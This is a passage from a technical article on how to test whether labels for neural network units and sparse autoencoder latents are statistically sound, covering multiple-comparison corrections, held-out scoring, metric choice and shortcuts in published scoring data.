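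The share of the unit's activating inputs that contain the concept can be estimated more accurately from the same data. The first section calls this measure recall, though Yan and colleagues call it precision. It depends only on the inputs on which the unit fires. If those are the top 5% of the 50,000 images, there are 2,500 of them, and the margin for 20,000 concepts is about ±0.05. The share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit fires, which the first section calls precision and Yan and colleagues call recall, depends only on the 50 images that contain the concept, so its margin is again ±0.37. In their simulations of a rare concept, estimates of this second measure and of AUROC were also much less accurate than estimates of the first. It is therefore much easier to learn whether a unit's firing usually means the concept is present than whether the unit fires on most cases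 of a rare concept.

The theorem is also conservative, because it has to hold for any unit and any list and does not account for overlap between concepts. When Yan and colleagues used real neurons from the last layer of an image classifier, each paired with the class it was trained to predict, the AUROC estimates were much more accurate than in their synthetic test. Many labels will be right even when the margin is too wide for the data to guarantee them.

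### Published labels with significance values

Few labelling methods report whether a match could be due to chance, but INVERT does (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*). It chooses the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest AUROC. AUROC is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test statistic, which is used to check whether one group tends to have higher values than another, so each label can have a p-value. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all the labels that INVERT chose had p-values below 0.005.

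Bykov and colleagues use the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and their test, as they describe it, does not correct for the number of labels searched. The search covers 1,473 concepts (the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories). For a neuron unrelated to any of them, about seven concepts should have p-values of 0.005 or lower by chance.

Adding a Bonferroni correction would probably change few of the results. With 50 images per class, a concept needs an AUROC of roughly 0.58 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and roughly 0.67 after correcting for 1,473 concepts. One of INVERT's labels, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", scored 0.96 on a set of about 150 images.

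But combining concepts makes the search much larger. Three concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT give about 100 billion possible formulas, counting different orderings separately. INVERT scores a small fraction of them, but it uses the scores at each step to choose which formulas to try next, so a strict correction has to cover every formula it could have reached. The vehicle label would pass even this correction. Labels that apply to only a few images are less reliable. In one layer of a network trained to recognise places, allowing two concepts instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.997, but the overlap between the neuron's active regions and the concept, the measure used by Network Dissection, fell from 0.006 to 0.002. The larger search may have found combinations that apply to very few images, where a nearly perfect AUROC is easy to get by luck. Bykov and colleagues offer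 a setting that excludes such labels.

They also tested INVERT on the output neurons of image classifiers, where the correct label is known because each neuron stands for one class. INVERT named the correct class for 73%, 82% and 87% of the neurons in three classifiers, while Network Dissection did so for about 19% in each. This is good evidence that searching a list can find true labels. But a low p-value doesn't establish that a label is correct, because a neuron trained to detect one breed of dog will also respond to similar breeds, and the wrong breed could be a highly significant label.

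Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, did correct for every pair of neuron and label. They searched TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for neurons that respond to a single type of medical diagnosis, using hospital emergency records. The model has 2,304 neurons, and they multiplied each p-value by twice that number and then by the number of diagnoses. They applied this correction to the best pair of neuron and diagnosis in each of four prediction tasks.

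Two of the four pairs passed. The other two had corrected p-values of 0.89 and 1.00. The pair at 0.89 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.0002, so it would have looked like a clear discovery without the correction. Knauer and Rodner note that their test assumes independent scores, and that scores from related diagnoses and connected layers aren't independent. One pair that passed linked a neuron to transport accidents, but the inputs most informative about that neuron's activation were recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the urgency of the case. Knauer and Rodner suggest that these inputs could be signs of a chest injury from a crash, but the neuron could just as well be tracking how ill the patient is.

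A table of uncorrected p-values can still be useful if it covers every label tested. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 200 latents in each of 27 set-ups for image models, then predict the latents' activations on other images. The predictions correlated with the activations at p < 0.05 for 36% to 81% of latents, depending on the set-up. If every label were worthless, about 5% would pass this test, or 10 of the 200. By the Benjamini-Hochberg reasoning in reverse, chance would account for at most about 14% of the passes in the worst set-up (10 of 72) and 6% in the best (10 of 162).

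Those estimates are probably too favourable. Each test used only ten images, divided into 16 patches, and patches from the same image resemble one another. A label can also pass the test but predict poorly. In one set-up, 43% of the latents passed although the median correlation was 0.004. Some of the significant correlations there were probably negative, which would mean that those labels pointed to the wrong patches.

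### The knockoffs study

Latents that fire on the same texts tend to pass or fail a test together, which makes ordinary corrections either unreliable or too strict. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used Model-X knockoffs, a method designed for correlated variables, to find which latents carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The study tested the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an autoencoder trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences that people had marked as positive or negative.

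The procedure gives each latent an artificial rival:

1. For each latent, generate a synthetic variable (its knockoff) that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the sentiment marks.
2. Fit one model that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
3. Subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the latent's weight, and call the result W.
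4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and accept the latents with W ≥ t.

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large losses therefore estimates how many of the large wins were due to chance, and the threshold keeps the expected share of chance wins among the latents that pass at 10%. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents, about a quarter, passed. At most 11 can have lost to their knockoffs by that margin or more.

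Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these latents carry information relevant to the task and that 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The first conclusion is reasonable for the 129 latents that passed, with some allowance for the assumptions, but failing the test doesn't show that a latent is noise or a spurious correlation. The test measures what each latent adds to the others, so a latent can fail because another one carries the same information. It can also fail because its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. A latent that responds to commas or to actors' names should fail a test about sentiment, but it may still be a real feature.

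The guarantee also requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar assumes a normal distribution, which poorly describes latents that are zero on many sentences. The knockoffs are also generated randomly, and Enkhbayar reports results from only one seed, so another run might select a somewhat different set of latents.

Nobody wrote labels in this study. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what the selected latents represent, and that it shows association, not cause. The latent with the highest W was active on 74% of the sentences. It might respond to words of praise or to a feature of style that is more common in favourable reviews, and it would have passed in either case. The finding that a quarter passed measures how many latents are associated with one task, so it isn't a success rate for labels.

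### Limits of the corrections

When a language model writes labels freely, there is no list to count, so one can only set a rough ceiling on the search by limiting the length of the label. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives about 3 × 10²¹ five-word strings, but most are nonsense or near-duplicates, so this count greatly overstates the number of distinct ideas. If each string described an independent concept found in 5% of texts, some 300 million would fit all ten top examples by chance. Even then, only eighteen examples would be enough to pass a Bonferroni correction, provided that the label fitted every one. However, an explainer that has already read the examples doesn't choose among phrases at random.

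The frequency of the concept is a more practical problem. For concepts on a fixed list, somebody has already marked where each one occurs. For a free-text label, somebody has to check random texts to see how often it applies, and few people do. "Actions performed by a subject or object", one of the labels that Cunningham and colleagues printed, probably describes most texts. If it fits 90% of them, it will fit all ten of a unit's top examples by chance about 35% of the time.

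Carlson avoids the counting problem by testing before labelling. In a typical use, an economist wants to know how some information changes people's answers to an open question. The method tests about 10,000 unlabelled SAE latents for a difference between the people who received the information and those who didn't, and corrects for that known number of tests. A language model then labels the latents that passed. The correction covers the differences between groups but not the labels, so a separate check scores the labels on unused texts.

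The chance calculation also assumes that, for an irrelevant concept, the top ten texts behave like ten independent random draws. Often they don't, because large text collections contain many near-copies and many passages from the same site or author. Suppose that a unit's top ten texts come from just two documents, five from each, and that a concept found in one passage of a document also appears in the others. There are then only two independent observations. An irrelevant concept with a frequency of 5% will be in both documents with probability 0.0025, so two or three of 1,000 such concepts should fit all ten texts by chance. The usual formula would give each of them a p-value of about one in ten trillion, which would stay significant after any correction researchers are likely to apply.

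Even with independent texts, many explanations of the same unit can pass a test against chance. If a unit responds to the layout of court judgments, its top examples will be full of judges, dates, Latin phrases and numbered paragraphs. All of these are associated with the unit, so an explanation based on any of them would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes harder cases in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights, so the choice of comparison matters as much as the threshold. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that the knockoffs study selects latents by their association with a task, which doesn't show what happens when someone changes them.

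A statistically significant label can still be wrong. INVERT labelled one neuron in an image classifier "African chameleon", with a p-value below 0.05. Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images with printed watermarks to the dataset, half in Chinese characters and half in Latin letters, and added both kinds of watermark to the list of concepts. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99.

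## Testing a label on examples it was not written from

If we test a label on examples the explainer never read, we don't need to count the phrases it might have chosen. The explainer settled on the label before the test, so these examples can't have influenced its choice.

### Splitting the data

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two parts, keeping passages from the same document or website together.
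2. Rank the texts in one part by the unit's activation, and write a label from the top examples.
3. Fix the wording of the label and the rule for deciding whether a text matches it.
4. Rank the texts in the other part, and count how many of the top examples there match.

Suppose the label is "sport", and 5% of texts mention sport. If sport has nothing to do with the unit, three or more of ten fresh top examples will mention it with probability 0.012, so three matches are enough to pass at the 5% level. Two are not enough, because two or more occur by chance about 9% of the time. If the label had been found by searching 1,000 concepts on the same ten texts used to test it, it would need six matches.

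A catalogue of labels still needs a correction for the number of units. If 10,000 units all had worthless labels for concepts this common, about 115 of them would have three or more matches. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests raises the requirement to six matches, compared with eight when correcting for the ten million pairs of units and concepts. The result still depends on how common the concept is.

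If the label fails on fresh texts and the researcher rewrites it after reading the failures, testing the new label requires a third set of texts, because the new label was partly written from the second. Near-copies are a problem that is harder to notice. When the same news article appears on a hundred websites, a careless split puts copies in both the set used to write the label and the set used to test it.

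Passing this test shows only that the label's fit is not due to luck. A label that fits only three of the ten strongest examples passes, even though it is a poor description. Fresh top examples also don't show whether the label fits weaker activations.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Reading fresh texts for thousands of units takes people too long, so language models usually do it. Bills and colleagues introduced a method called simulation, in which a second model (the scorer) reads the label and a new text and predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for random guesses.

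Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to score the labels for their SAE latents. After GPT-4 wrote a label, GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. None of these fragments was used to write the label, so the split is proper, but the test covers only 640 tokens. They skipped any latent whose activation varied on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the rarest latents have no score.

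Simulation is slow because the scorer must produce a number for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed two tasks that need less computation. In detection, the scorer is given a handful of texts and predicts which ones activate the unit. The activating texts come from different tenths of the unit's activation range, and the others are random texts on which it doesn't fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the scorer predicts whether they are the ones that activate the unit. Fuzzing can expose errors that detection misses. If a unit responds to the word "mayor", the label "names of cities" might do well at detection because the two often occur in the same text, but in fuzzing it would lead the scorer to reject a correct highlight on "mayor".

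A low score can mean that the explainer described the unit badly or that the unit has no short description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that these two causes are hard to separate when a label is scored by how well it predicts activations. High scores can also mislead, because a scorer can sometimes get part of the score without using the label.

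### How the choice of test texts decides the result

The results of all three methods depend heavily on which texts the scorer is given. Take a second collection of a million texts with the same counts as the first section's example. The unit fires on 1,000 texts, the concept is in 20,000, and the two overlap in 300, including the 20 texts with the highest activations. Suppose the scorer predicts firing for every text that contains the concept and for no others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on firing texts and its accuracy on non-firing texts, so guessing gives 0.50.

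| Firing texts in the test | Non-firing texts in the test | Correct on firing texts | Correct on non-firing texts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | Random | 100% | 98% | 0.99 |
| All 1,000 | Random | 30% | 98% | 0.64 |
| Top 20 | Only those containing the concept | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same unit, label and scorer. A researcher who tests the label on top examples against random texts would report that it is nearly perfect, although its recall is 30% and its precision is 1.5%.

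Sampling from the unit's whole activation range, as detection does, reveals the label's low recall and lowers the score to 0.64. It reveals little of the low precision, because few random texts contain the concept. There is a 67% chance that none of twenty random non-firing texts contains it, in which case the test includes no text where the label wrongly predicts firing.

Choosing non-firing texts that contain the concept exposes false predictions, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The scorer predicts "fires" for every text in this test, so the balanced accuracy would be 0.50 even if the unit fired on 99% of the texts containing the concept and the researcher had picked the few exceptions. A better way to learn whether a label is too broad is to sample texts that contain the concept, without looking at the activations, and count how many activate the unit. Here, 1.5% of the sampled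 texts would activate it.

### The audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues did roughly this in 2023 for the labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Both models are now old, and a current explainer would probably write better labels, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the audit is still the clearest case of high-scoring labels doing poorly on a broader test.

About 1,700 of the neurons, or 0.6%, had labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues had said such labels accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues picked 300 of these neurons at random. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5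 judge whether these fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 score 0.56. Labels paired with randomly chosen neurons had an F1 score of 0.00, so GPT-4's labels were informative. But even these labels, the best in the set, covered only half of what made the neurons fire.

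Among the 300, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1). But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so the two could still be related across the full range.

Simulation had missed these errors because it used five top excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of excerpts, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is

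1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.005.

So this label, with a precision of 0.50, would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200.

The audit may have made the labels look worse than they are. A firing threshold above zero would probably have raised recall. The 20 phrases also don't reflect how often each one occurs in ordinary writing, so 0.64 is not the precision on web text. Some labels are too vague to test fairly. More than 30% of the labels in the full set include the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients.

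Huang and colleagues tested whether several neurons with similar labels represent a concept together. They trained a small classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest to a given label. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on 16 random neurons, so with that many neurons, choosing them by label made little difference.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output. In one task, they run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activations of a group of neurons. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Similar tasks covered units of measurement, verb tenses and capital cities.

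In each task, the researchers compared three ways of choosing which neurons to change: by GPT-4's labels, at random, and by how closely each neuron's activation followed the relevant words. On most tasks, the labels did about as well as random choice. Labels about numbers did better than random choice but far worse than choosing by activation. Some neurons did matter to the tasks. In the first layer, the 20% whose activation followed the words most closely produced 80% of the effect.

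Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected. This is weaker evidence about the labels, because a label can correctly describe what a neuron responds to even when the model represents the concept across hundreds of neurons.

### Testing the scoring methods

Several other common scores have the same weakness as simulation on top and random excerpts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by writing 19 earlier evaluation methods in one form. Each method compares a unit's activations on a set of inputs with a record of whether the concept is present in each input, according to human raters, an annotated dataset or a model. The methods differ mainly in the metric they use. Simulation computes a correlation. Network Dissection computes intersection over union (IoU), the overlap ratio described in the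 first section. Asking people whether the top examples fit a label measures recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the metrics themselves. They started with a label known to be right and damaged it in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the marks showing where the concept is present, as if the label were too narrow ("black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats).
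- In the extra-labels test, they added marks to random inputs until there were twice as many, as if the label were too broad ("animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs).

A useful metric should give the damaged label a lower score. To pass, a metric had to lower the score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The tests included real neurons from image and language models and simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly.

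Balanced accuracy can stay almost perfect even when a label is much too broad. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of a million texts, and the label fits exactly those. If we broaden the label to fit 1,000 more texts on which the unit doesn't fire, precision drops from 1 to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71. Balanced accuracy only drops to 0.9995, because the 1,000 errors are a tiny share of the 999,000 non-firing texts.

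The results for real neurons were:

| Metric | Score dropped, missing labels | Score dropped, extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUROC, as used by INVERT | 53% | 100% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
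| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 96% | 99% | Yes |

Correlation passes when the inputs are a uniform sample and fails when half of them are top examples, so the problem with the usual simulation score is how its inputs are sampled. The AUROC result matters for INVERT, the labelling method from the previous section, because its labels often have an AUROC above 0.9. Such a score is good evidence that the neuron responds to the things named, but weak evidence that it responds to nothing else.

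Rare concepts cause most of the failures. On simulated neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test. SAE latents fire rarely by design, so the choice of metric matters most for them.

A metric that fails a test can still help distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons whose correct label is known, used each metric to score every pairing of neuron and label, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation over all inputs reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and precision 0.80, although precision had failed the missing-labels test. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Most published labels rely on measures close to these last two.

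### Human ratings beyond the top examples

Measuring correlation over all inputs is expensive because someone has to check each input for the concept, which costs about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) solve this with importance sampling in *Beyond Top Activations*. A correlation is the average, over all images, of the neuron's activation times the concept's presence, after both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images with large products affect this average most, so the method draws them more often. The activations are already available, and SigLIP, a model trained on images and text that takes little compute to run, estimates where the concept is present. The method also draws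 some images uniformly, so that any image could be chosen.

Each image then gets a weight that cancels the unequal sampling. An image that is fifty times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample counts one fiftieth as much. The usual simulation score also oversamples the top examples but does not correct for it.

Raters make mistakes too, and the study estimates that they are wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, most "yes" answers would then be errors, and a majority vote doesn't fix this. Suppose 5% of images contain the concept, and two of three raters say that it is in a particular image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

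(0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05) / (0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 + 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15.

The method uses this probability in place of the majority's "yes". It can also start from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a flat 5%.

Importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and combining the ratings this way cut the number of ratings by about 3. Together they reduced the cost of rating 1,000 labels from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The labels came from five methods, applied to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. One of the five, Describe-and-Dissect, has a language model write a description from the most strongly activating images. These are the average correlations between labels and activations:

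| Method | Flat 5% starting estimate | SigLIP starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT (one concept) | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |

Linear Explanations ranked first either way. It is the only one of the five methods that fits its labels to the whole range of activations, and the researchers think this is why it did best. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models, focus on strongly activating images and tend to produce labels that are too specific.

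Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less secure than the right-hand column suggests. This version of Linear Explanations learns its labels from SigLIP's estimates, and the same family of models helps to score them in that column. With the flat estimate, *Beyond Top Activations* reports a difference between the two methods that could easily be chance for one classifier (p = 0.43) and narrowly misses significance for the other (p = 0.06). The lead over the other three methods is significant for both classifiers.

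The study also broke the rule about separate data, at least in its first version. Oikarinen and colleagues generated the labels from the ImageNet validation images, except for methods that need their own dataset, and used the same images for the human ratings. Methods that search a list for the best match on those images may have gained a little from this. Reusing the data can't explain the low scores, since it would normally raise them.

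The scores are low partly because each label could name only one concept. When Linear Explanations could combine several concepts, its average correlation in one classifier rose from 0.24 to 0.38, as scored by SigLIP alone. Rater errors also lower the measured correlations. The researchers add that language-model methods might do better on SAE latents, whose strongest examples are more typical of their other examples.

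Even weak labels were useful for finding neurons. For each category in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers chose the neuron whose label was closest to the category's name and used its activation to recognise that category. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.70 and 0.79 for the four labelling methods. The neurons came from a classifier trained on different photographs.

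### Labels tested across the activation range

Cunningham and colleagues worried that their scores depended on mixing top and random fragments, so they repeated the scoring with random fragments alone. The scores fell considerably, but labels for SAE latents still scored higher than those for the comparison units, which included individual positions in the model's activations and random directions. The advantage was clearest in the early layers. Labels written from the top examples therefore carried some information about ordinary text as well.

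The test probably understates how good the labels are. A latent that fires on few tokens may not activate strongly in any of ten random fragments, which leaves little for the label to predict. Cunningham and colleagues expected this to hurt the SAE latents more than the comparison units, because the latents fire less often.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, avoid the shortage of strong examples by selecting test texts evenly across the activation range. They tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders. An explainer writes a label from strongly activating examples. A judge then uses only that label to rank three held-out texts by activation, one each with low, medium and high activation. A random guess is right one time in six, or 17%.

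Zhang and Wang expected the latents that contribute most to a model's total activation to have the clearest meanings, but found the opposite. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the autoencoders, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the seven autoencoder types. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because an average over all latents gives the few dominant ones little weight.

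The finding holds up reasonably well, though the effect is small. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often, asked for longer labels, and swapped the models that wrote and judged the labels. A wrong order could also mean that the explainer labeled a latent with a single meaning poorly, but they found the same pattern in artificial data where the concepts are known and no language model does the judging. The p-value of less than one in ten million makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the autoencoders were trained on the same few language models, so they aren't independent. Most of those models are small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, although some checks on models of up to 32 billion gave similar results.

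For labels in general, the more important result is that both groups scored far above 17%. The labels carried information about how strongly a latent responds, even to texts outside its top examples. The test is less able to detect labels that are too broad, because it picks texts by activation and would only by chance include one that matches the label but activates the latent weakly.

Goldberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *SuperActivators* that only the extreme upper end of the activation range signals a concept reliably, which would support relying on the strongest activations. They studied directions that represent a chosen concept, whereas neuron labelling starts with a unit and looks for a concept to describe it. If their claim also holds for labelled units, a label like "Golden Gate Bridge" can be accurate as long as it comes with an activation threshold. The test examples should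 then include everything above that threshold and a sample of texts about the bridge that fall below it.

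## Checking that the score measures the explanation

A high score on fresh texts is evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to answer correctly. Sometimes the scorer could have done without it because researchers built the test items in a way that revealed the answers. A score can also be so noisy that another small set of texts would have produced a very different one. Testing on texts the explainer hasn't seen doesn't prevent either problem.

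### Getting the answers without the label

Researchers found such shortcuts in tests of language understanding in 2018. In a task called natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It answered 67% of one large test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used words like "nobody" and "never", and the classifier learned to recognize contradictions by those words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of check on ten datasets and recommends including it with every new dataset.

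Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, did the equivalent for neuron labels. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels for SAE latents together with the items used to score them. Chen took 500 random latents from one autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the 1,001 fuzzing runs stored for them. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the label. A typical run has 20 texts on which the latent fires and five on which it doesn't, and the site's software prepares the two kinds differently:

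- It cuts each firing text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the highest activation, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark.
- A non-firing text has no activations to guide the marks, so the software picks positions at random. But it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks keep landing on the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

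A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Counting the marks works almost as well (0.969), because non-firing texts have 3.6 marks on average and firing texts have 1.9. The language models that were given the label and the text averaged 0.838.

The reason is clear if we rewrite balanced accuracy as

½ × (1 + share of firing texts answered "yes" − share of non-firing texts answered "yes").

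For the ninth-token rule, the difference between the two shares is about 0.96. A rule that uses only the marks can score above 0.5 only if the marks follow a different pattern in firing and non-firing texts. Chen therefore suggests giving each non-firing text the marks of a randomly chosen firing text, so that every such rule would score 0.5 on average. The paper proves this but doesn't include a test built that way.

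The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia doesn't store the originals, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the site used a different seed, the marks on non-firing texts would be in other places. With marks in random positions, about a fifth of the non-firing texts would have one on the ninth token, and the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880. It would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule doesn't use positions, so its result doesn't depend on the seed.

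Changing the crop doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Some newer runs on Neuronpedia use 127-token texts in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. But the non-firing texts still have about twice as many marks, and the counting rule scores 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models, though this comparison covers only 12 latents. EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, doesn't centre the texts by default either, but it always marks the same position in non-firing texts, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Gururangan and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two answers, so they preferred to balance such cues across the answers.

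Chen also found that delphi leaks test data to the explainer. It picks the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same seed, so for every latent the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test texts.

Simulation, in which the scorer predicts activations, has shortcuts too. On Neuronpedia's 17-token texts, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL, the five top-activating texts for each neuron come first in the file. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the result shows that a scorer can get a fair correlation by distinguishing strongly activating texts from random ones,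 without identifying which words in them matter.

### Whether the scorers used the shortcut

A shortcut in the data is harmless if the scorer ignores it. A scorer that followed only the ninth-token rule would score about 0.98, and the language models scored well below that. Chen also looked at the items the rule gets wrong. The first 50 latents on the site included only 16 such items for each of three scorers. Eleven were firing texts with no mark on the centre token. The scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of these, a slightly higher share than for firing texts with the mark. The other five were non-firing texts with a mark on the centre token, and all three scorers rejected every one.

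There is no sign that the scorers relied on the position of the marks, though a test with 16 items could easily miss a weak tendency. They may have used the number of marks, since they did somewhat better on latents where the counting rule did better (rank correlation of about 0.3). But latents that fire sharply on one token may also be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

To find out whether the shortcut changes which latents look well explained, Chen built test texts without the position cue. These "natural windows" are 64-token passages of web text. For each latent, five have the strongest activation at a random position and five are chosen at random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its average correlation fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts to 0.331 on the natural windows, and was lower for 44 of 49 latents. The natural windows are also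 longer and contain a larger share of random text, so the missing cue may not fully explain the drop.

The order of the latents changed less than the level of their scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, and a test Chen specified in advance did not show that the shortcut reorders latents. However, the test was not very sensitive, because on artificial rankings it reliably detected harm only when the shortcut contributed around 70% of the score.

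A fuzzing score of 0.84 isn't enough to show that a label is right, because one can score higher without a label. This doesn't mean that the labels on Neuronpedia are wrong. Comparing the scores of two latents from the same pipeline is probably safer than comparing scores from pipelines that build their items differently.

The risk is greater when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a latent, given its label, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on latents it had not seen in training. An identical model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83% as much, so the first model had mostly learned how the texts were cut and what usually appears in the middle. The first model's correlation fell to 0.193 on natural windows.

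### Comparing with a shuffled label

Chen recommends printing, beside every published score, the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. This rule may use anything about how the researchers built the items, such as positions, marks and order, but not the label or the words of the text. Shuffling the labels, so that each unit is scored with a different unit's label, gives another useful comparison. A score counts as evidence about the label if it beats the best rule and shuffling lowers it to the rule's score or below.

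On the natural windows, the best single position for all 49 latents gives a correlation of only 0.015. Jev and an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both did much better than this, and both lost nearly everything when the labels were wrong:

| Scorer | Real label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.194 | 0.019 |

This is good evidence that the labels carry real information and that the scorers use it. Llama did better with the real label for 41 of the 49 latents. But it didn't clearly beat a harder baseline, for which Chen used the true activations to find the best position for each latent separately. That baseline averages 0.171, and Llama beat it for only 25 latents, while Jev beat it for 38. Since the baseline requires the true activations, no scorer could use it as a shortcut. It mainly shows how high a correlation can get by luck with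 only ten texts per latent.

Some shuffled labels are easier to beat than others, depending on where they come from. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels on randomly chosen neurons, which is an easy test because a random neuron usually has nothing to do with the label. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) used a tougher comparison. It studied SAE latents in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. Another model labelled each latent by describing video clips in which its activation rose. A judge then used the label to predict the latent's activation on clips that hadn't been used for labelling, and did the same with a different latent's label. The average AUROC was 0.76 with the right label and 0.58 with the wrong one, and the right label scored higher in 11 of 12 cases.

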